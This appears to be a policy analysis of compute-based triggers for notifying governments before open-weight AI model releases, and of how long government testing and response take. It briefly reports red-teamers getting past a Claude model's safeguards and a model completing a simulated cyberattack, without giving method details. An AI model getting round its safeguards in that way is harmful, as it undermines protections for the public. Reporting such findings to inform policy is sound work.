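Whether California or the EU can enforce its law against Moonshot matters only if Kimi K3 meets that law's trigger. Most of these laws use training compute as the trigger. Outsiders can estimate it for many open-weight models because the developers publish the necessary figures. None of the major open-weight models with a usable estimate passes the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and few pass the EU's threshold of 10^25.

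### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token of training text. For each parameter, processing a token takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Many recent open-weight models have a sparse design known as *mixture of experts*. The developer divides the model into many parts, and only a few of them process any given token. The idle parts need almost no computing, so the estimate counts only the active parameters:

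training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

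6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek used less than a tenth of the computing power that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but reported better results on most benchmarks. If the EU's duty had been in force in 2024, only Meta, of the two companies, would have had to notify the Commission.

If a developer keeps the number of training tokens secret, training compute can also be estimated from processor time. OpenAI disclosed that training its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 is rated at just under 10^15 operations a second for the kind of arithmetic common in training, so the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24 operations at full speed. But processors spend much of their time waiting for data, and at a more typical 40% of the rated speed, the total would be about 3 × 10^24.

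The formula covers only the main training run. California also counts later training, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this includes reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts at tasks. Later training took only about 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million processor hours, but it may make a large difference for newer models, which get much more reinforcement learning.

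### Eight releases against the thresholds

The table applies these methods to eight open-weight models. The revenue column matters because the state laws impose their fullest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Model and developer | Released | Training compute | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Revenue over $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
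| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | Unknown |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | About 3 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not | Probably not |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
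| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

Being open does not exempt any of the eight from the state laws or the EU's notification rule, but it would exclude all of them from the White House's voluntary framework.

A developer can quickly drop below a threshold. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick nine months after Llama 3.1 405B, and training Maverick took about a seventeenth as much compute because it has only 17 billion active parameters. Meta also distilled Maverick from a much larger model, Behemoth.

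Kimi K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters is not enough to estimate its training compute. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters, used 32 billion of them for each token, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 had the same proportion of active parameters and trained on the same amount of text, its main run would have taken about 8.3 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Twice as much text would have put it well over. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 with a model of that design, Moonshot would have needed about 186 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as it used for K2, or an enormous amount of later training. K3 may well have required a notice in the EU but probably fell outside California's law.

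### Leading models below 10^26

In October 2025, Orrick expected more models to cross California's threshold of 10^26 operations as computing improved and investment continued, which could have made the law broader than its drafters intended. The opposite problem has since appeared. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the company's 2026 Claude models stayed below the threshold.

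According to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic added that many of the models used "considerably less" and clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. That makes the figures roughly comparable with California's definition, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold just by leaving out later training.

Anthropic may still fall under the state laws despite Kaplan's disclosure. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, thinks the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may be above that threshold. If so, Anthropic would still need a safety framework and have to submit summaries of internal use. But a transparency report is due only for a frontier model, so the laws would not require one for most of the year's Claude releases.

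A company whose models all stay below 10^26 has none of these duties, even if it publishes the weights of a model as capable as one of Anthropic's. An open-weight developer is more likely than Anthropic to stay below that threshold, because it usually trains later, with less money, and can use methods others have already worked out.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series and lowered his estimate after the disclosure. Officials who rely on outside estimates could therefore wrongly suspect a company of ignoring the law. Estimates are more reliable for open-weight models because anyone can count the parameters in the published files, but developers often keep the amount of training text secret.

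### How developers get more from less compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. According to the research group Epoch AI, the researchers first put models' results on different benchmarks on a single scale. They then combined the trend in those results with data on training compute to separate the gains due to more computing from those due to better software.

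At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute required would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. A developer could then build a model as dangerous as today's best, and no law that depends on compute would require a notice.

The average may overstate how much small developers gain. Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, a sparse (mixture-of-experts) design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. But the open-weight models in the table took more than 10^24 operations to train, and sparse designs already work well at that scale.

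DeepSeek-V3 shows roughly how much computation a sparse design saves. If all 671 billion of its parameters had processed every token, training would have taken 6.0 × 10^25 operations, 18 times the actual figure. That model would probably have been more capable, so the factor of 18 overstates the saving for equal capability.

Distillation can save even more compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 reasoning model, to retrain smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. DeepSeek reported that a version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and that version was trained on them twice, the retraining took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a six-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A notification duty could cover R1, but no plausible compute threshold would cover the retraining.

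### What other triggers would catch

A false alarm, meaning a notice about a model that poses no serious danger, matters little if the developer only has to send an email. It matters much more if the developer then has to wait for government tests. Anthropic wants a lower threshold for large developers. It also wants governments to have the authority to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A lower threshold is much easier to justify for requiring notice than for the power to block.

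| Trigger | Releases in the table it would catch | What it would miss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | None with an estimate | Nearly all open-weight models | Very few |
| 10^25 operations | Llama 3.1 405B, perhaps Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V3 and similar sparse models | Some, mostly inefficient models |
| 10^24 operations | All five with an estimate | Small models retrained on a larger one's answers | Many |
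| Capability test | Any that score above the bar | Dangers the test does not cover | Few or many, depending on the bar |
| Revenue over $500 million | Those from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Amazon | Start-ups such as Moonshot | Every minor release by a large company |

#### Lower compute thresholds

A threshold of 10^25 would bring the American laws into line with the EU's but would still have missed four of the five models with an estimate. A threshold of 10^24 would have caught all five. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the computing for a run of that size costs about $700,000, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. Most of their models would be harmless. Lawmakers would also have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improve, and each reduction would cover more developers.

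#### Capability tests

Under a capability test, DeepSeek-V3 or a distilled model would trigger a notice if it could do something dangerous. The outcome depends heavily on where officials set the threshold. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated attack that British and American testers ran in July. It would have triggered a notice at a threshold of 12 steps but not at 25, even though no earlier open-weight model had done as well.

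Good tests can also be slow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. A small developer could not easily run such a test before each release, and a small difference between the groups might only mean that the novices used the model badly.

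Capability testing is also having trouble keeping up. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill their expected role. More recently, the evaluation group METR examined public models for abilities that speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Once the best models can do nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. The classified cyber benchmark used in the White House framework could have the same problem.

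Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that AI companies use it to set common limits on development. Unlike compute, it would account for better pretraining methods, but it would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* summarizes Kaplan's data, which include three Claude Sonnet models that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 reasoning model but scored 137, against 149 for o3.

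Companies measure loss on different texts, so a government would have to require a common test before it could set one trigger for all of them. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. A notification duty based on loss would have the same effect, since a developer could stop pretraining just short of the trigger and make up the difference in later training.

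#### Company-level triggers

A law can also cover every model from a company of a certain size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists criteria that include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It combines these with a test of whether the company has frontier AI systems.

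Company-level criteria would solve the problem of efficient training, because Amazon is a large company however little computing it used to train Ergo. A developer would also know years before a release whether the duty applied to it. But these criteria work badly for start-ups. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of companies that give their models away, and a criterion based on money raised would work better. Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in 2024, when its revenue was still small. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and paid for its early models without outside investors, might not meet either criterion.

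The false alarms would come mostly from large companies that publish many small models for tasks such as translation or speech recognition. These companies have the staff to send the notices, so the burden would fall mainly on the officials who read them. California's November recommendations could apply even more broadly, since the Governor of California announced baseline standards for "all AI companies". A notification duty with the same scope would miss very few developers, but officials would have to find the useful notices among thousands of others.

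### The case for keeping compute

Compute remains in use as a trigger despite this criticism, mainly because it is the only good measure of a model that a developer knows before training it. A company's revenue is also known in advance but does not distinguish a frontier model from a translation tool. If the government needs months to prepare, a rough trigger at the start of training can be more useful than an accurate one the week before release.

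SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The review must consider how early developers can tell whether the law will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the clarity of the law's thresholds, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

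Nesov offers another argument for using compute as the trigger. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since cut the requirement to a third. A developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match its successors. His figures are guesses, but the general point is reasonable, because the first model to reach a dangerous capability usually takes a lot of compute. A compute trigger therefore works well for warning governments about new capabilities, but less well for open-weight releases, which tend to reach the same capabilities later and with less compute.

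California's lawmakers foresaw the difficulty and wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had advised governments to be ready to adjust the threshold and to replace the measure behind it if that measure stops working. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and only the legislature can adopt them.

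The most promising option for open-weight models may be to keep the compute test but apply a much lower threshold only to developers that plan to publish the weights. A threshold of 10^24 would have caught all five models with a compute estimate. Exempting companies that train closed models of the same size would remove many of the false alarms. The duty would start once a developer had both a large enough model and a plan to publish it. The notice would sometimes come later than one based on compute alone, but officials would know from it that the weights were going to be public.

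## Whether the notice comes early enough to act on

Even a trigger that covered every dangerous open-weight model would fail if the notice left officials no time to respond. Of the laws, orders and bills discussed so far, only Senator Warner's bill would guarantee a set number of days' notice before release. It would give the NSA 21 days, one fewer than American testers took to assess a single open-weight model in the summer of 2026.

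### Lead times side by side

The warning a rule would usually give often differs from the legal minimum, because developers plan large training runs months ahead and test finished models before release. The likely figures below are estimates for a model whose developer first releases it by publishing the weights. The EU estimates assume a three-month training run and up to four weeks of testing.

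| Rule or event | Legal minimum | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports proposed under Executive Order 14110 | None; notice could follow release | Several months for a run planned well ahead |
| SB 53 | 0 days | 0 days |
| RAISE Act | 0 days | 0 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | None; notice could follow release in rare cases | 90 to 120 days |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | 0 days | 0 days, because the framework excludes open models |
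| Great American AI Act (draft) | 0 days | 0 days |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | None set | Unknown; months if companies must register when training starts |
| Warner bill | 21 days | 21 days or slightly more |
| Kimi K3's announcement (voluntary) | None | 11 days (actual) |

Moonshot's announcement gave governments more time than California's or New York's law would have. Moonshot also disclosed that it would make the weights public and by what date. A developer doesn't have to include either detail in its EU notice.

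### How a quarterly report could arrive after release

The quarterly rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would usually have given early warning of a training run, but a company could have trained and released a model between filing dates. Suppose a company that already owns a large cluster files its report on April 15 and decides the next day to train a new model. It starts on April 20, finishes on June 20 and publishes the weights on July 1, before its next quarterly report is due. Two months is long enough for a large training run, since a cluster at the order's speed threshold, running at 40% of its rated speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

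The next report is due on July 15, 90 days after the decision and 14 days after the weights went online, so the lead time is −14 days.

That report is only the first email. If BIS sends its questions the same day, one full round of answers can take another 51 days, so BIS might not have them until September 4, 141 days after the decision and 65 days after publication.

Few companies would move this fast, and most would have listed a run of that size as planned in an earlier report. Still, a deadline tied to the decision would have closed the gap with little added burden. If BIS had used the 15-day limit that the Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies, the first notice would have arrived by May 1, 61 days before the weights were released.

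### How long government tests take

Response time is harder to establish than lead time, because governments rarely publish how long they spend on a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the entries. The UK's AI Security Institute spent 8 days on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 3 working days on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. CAISI, its American counterpart, had a one-week window for each.

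The developer offered these periods, and the testers may have needed longer. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that also had early access to Opus 4.6, declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. METR, another outside group, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of systemic risk.

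CAISI's work on a Chinese open-weight model is better evidence of how long a full assessment takes, because no launch date cut it short. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, and released the findings on July 17. The testers may have started after the first day or had other work, so 22 days is an upper estimate of the work involved, though it is a fair measure of how long officials waited for the answer.

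UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint test of Kimi K3 within seven days of the model's hosted launch. But they called the test preliminary, and they based K3's overall cyber score on one benchmark, while other models' scores drew on several.

Officials can act on test results before publishing anything. US AISI (now CAISI) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release on October 22, 2024, but dated its technical report November 19 (US AISI, 2024). That 28-day delay matters to the public and foreign governments, but not to an agency that already has the results.

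There is no comparable figure for the reviews under Executive Order 14409. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that when the White House finished designing the tests in August, an official would not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report results. On present evidence, a quick check takes about a week and a full assessment takes three to four weeks.

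### The order that took two Claude models offline

After testing, officials still need time to decide what to do and then do it. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how fast they can act when they want to.

The government knew about the models well before it acted. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, which was built on the same underlying model but had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's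 Fable*, 2026).

Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, wrote on launch day that his team had got past Fable's safeguards within hours of receiving access (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). After two more days of work, the method sometimes allowed multi-step attacks.

A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, led the government to force a worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models in roughly a day. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11 that his researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

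Undoing the decision took much longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, which was 18 days after it imposed them. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic also reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. If the company's own account is right, the technique had not made anything new possible. Officials appear to have acted before they examined the evidence. If they had examined it first, their response would have taken closer to three weeks than one day.

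### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

The government stepped in earlier with OpenAI's next model. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's abilities before launch, though the date of the first briefing is not public. The White House's cyber and science offices then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

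Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on June 24 that the government had asked the company to slow its next model's release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The model went to around 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions.

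On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 (*Scoop*, 2026), and the company released it to everyone two days later.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government first knew of the model | Weeks before June 9 | Before June 24; exact date unknown |
| Event that led to action | Amazon's report, June 11 | OpenAI's briefing, date unknown |
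| Restriction began | June 12 | June 26 |
| Restriction ended | June 30 | July 9 |
| Length of restriction | 18 days | 13 days |

A White House official denied that any approval had been given, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. A month earlier, an administration official had told Axios that anything at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

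### Why these cases flatter the government

Both episodes make the government look better prepared than it would be for an open-weight release. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy called Bessent. A directive on the third day still worked because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. It would not have worked if people had already downloaded the weights.

Officials had 13 days to test GPT-5.6 while some customers were already using it. An open-weight developer could give officials a similar period by hosting the model for selected partners before releasing the weights.

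The Anthropic case also shows the limits of notice. Officials had weeks of warning and access to the safeguards, but the finding that alarmed them came from another company after release. Thousands of customers will always try more things than a few dozen testers. For published weights, testing before release has to catch nearly everything that matters.

The law may also be less favourable to an order blocking an open-weight release. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. If they do, an order against publishing them would face a harder test than one against selling access to a service, because American courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication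 in advance. A developer could ask a judge to suspend such an order within days.

In one respect, open weights should make officials more willing to act early, because nobody can reverse a publication that they wrongly allow. If they wrongly delay one, it can still go ahead a few weeks later, as GPT-5.6's release did.

### The margin in three cases

These episodes and tests make it possible to replace the invented 25-day response time of the earlier examples with figures closer to practice:

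response time = testing + decision + action

A quick response takes 9 days. Testing takes 7, as it did for Kimi K3, and deciding and acting take 1 day each, which is about the pace of the Anthropic directive. A full response takes 30 days. The assessment takes 22, as it did for GLM-5.2, and the other 8 are assumptions, with 5 for a considered decision and 3 to issue and enforce an order.

The lead time for Kimi K3 was 11 days. That is 2 days more than the quick response needs, but 19 days less than the 30 needed for the full response. Under Warner's bill, the lead time would be 21 days, which would leave 12 days to spare with the quick response but still be 9 days too short for the full one.

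In the EU, the Commission can receive its notice before there is anything to test. In the earlier example, the notice arrives on March 1 and training ends on May 30. If the developer then tests the finished model for four weeks and publishes it on June 27, the lead time is 118 days. Testers have to wait 90 of those days for the finished model, so the quick response ends 99 days after the notice and the full response 120 days after it.

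| Case | Lead time | Margin, quick response | Margin, full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's announcement | 11 days | 2 days | −19 days |
| Warner bill | 21 days | 12 days | −9 days |
| EU example with four weeks of testing | 118 days | 19 days | −2 days |

In all three cases, the length of the testing determines whether the response fits within the lead time. Faster decisions would not make the full response fit for K3 or under Warner's bill, because 22 days of testing alone exceed the lead time. Under Warner's bill, with the slower decision and order, the NSA would have to complete testing in under 13 days for the response to finish with time to spare.

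The EU figures also assume, favourably, that the Commission gets the model the day training ends and already knows the weights will be public. If it learned of the plan only a week before publication and started testing then, even the quick response would be two days late, although the Commission had received its notice almost four months before the release.

Even notice that leaves time to act is of little use to a government without the power to do so. British and American testers finished testing K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but neither government could have ordered the company to withhold them.

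### What a short notice can still achieve

An order to block a release achieves very little if it arrives a day late, but defensive work helps even when it is unfinished. A hospital that has fixed half of its serious flaws by the time the weights go online is safer than if it had fixed none.

Eleven or 21 days is short for repairing software. Project Zero, Google's security research team, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Users then have to install the fix. A 2019 directive gave US federal agencies 15 days to deal with critical flaws in internet-facing systems. If a fix already existed, an agency that took all 15 days would finish 6 days before release with the 21 days' notice in Warner's bill, but 4 days after release with the 11 days' notice given for K3. Small hospitals and utilities, with few technical staff, would probably take longer.

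Most of the time for repairs therefore has to come from the lag between closed models and the open models that match them. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. GLM-5.2 fits that range, since CAISI judged it about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 131 days earlier. Defenders who used Claude Opus 4.6 in February to search their own systems for flaws had longer to fix them than any notice in the table would have given.

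Anthropic provided this kind of head start with Mythos, which it released in April to 12 launch partners whose systems support critical American infrastructure. About 40 more software companies got access later. Both groups could find and patch flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The order's clearinghouse for software flaws could spread such fixes more widely.

A notice adds a release date to this head start. A utility that has been postponing an update has a reason to install it before that date. Security teams can put more people on duty for the first days after a release, and banks can delay risky changes to their systems. These steps don't require test results, so officials could send the warning on the day they receive the notice.

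Test results can make the warning more specific and help officials decide whom to contact first. K3 completed the simulated network attack once, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI then concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so well-protected companies were at less risk.

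A notice also lets testers prepare. They can reserve enough processors to run a very large model, write the necessary software and agree on access with the developer. K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests that the two institutes could run, and talking to Moonshot earlier might have solved this. Such preparation shortens the response time, so even a notice with no information about danger can make a timely response more likely.

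### The costs of a longer window

If 21 days are too few for a full assessment, a longer window could help, but the delay would burden open-weight developers relatively heavily. Another 30 days would lengthen the gap between their models and the best closed ones by between an eighth and a quarter.

Restrictions on models also hurt users. After the Anthropic shutdown, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight to a model they were using for vital research. A delay before release would not interrupt work this way, but it would keep a useful tool from defenders. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, argues that restrictions will leave the United States behind while criminals ignore them, and that officials should focus on making systems harder to attack. His argument counts against long waits but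 supports notice, because people who have to strengthen their systems benefit from knowing when to be ready.

Longer notice periods create more opportunities for leaks. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers. Anyone who stole an open-weight model 30 days before publication would have it for a month before most defenders did. The risk also grows with the number of partners given early access. Anthropic's list for Mythos reached 111 organizations and then grew by about 50, according to Herrera and Nolan. At the government's request, the company cut off a foreign telecommunications firm, which it could do because partners used Mythos on hosted servers. Developers should give early partners hosted access to open-weight models too, and let no copies of the weights out until release day.

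A long window also gives officials more leverage over companies. Roytburg and Nolan cite critics who fear that an informal system with no published criteria or right of appeal lets the government choose which companies reach the market. A short notice period with a fixed end date limits that leverage, because the developer may publish when the period ends unless officials have separate legal grounds to stop it.

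Developers might move abroad or publish through a foreign subsidiary. The June shutdown gave foreign governments a reason to welcome them, and French politicians responded by urging support for domestic companies such as Mistral. No major developer appears to have moved because of a notice rule, and leaving would be an extreme response to having to send an email three weeks before release, though a required wait of several months would be a stronger reason to go. Lawmakers can reduce the incentive by applying the duty to any model released in their market, as the EU does, so that a company could escape it only by also giving up its customers there.
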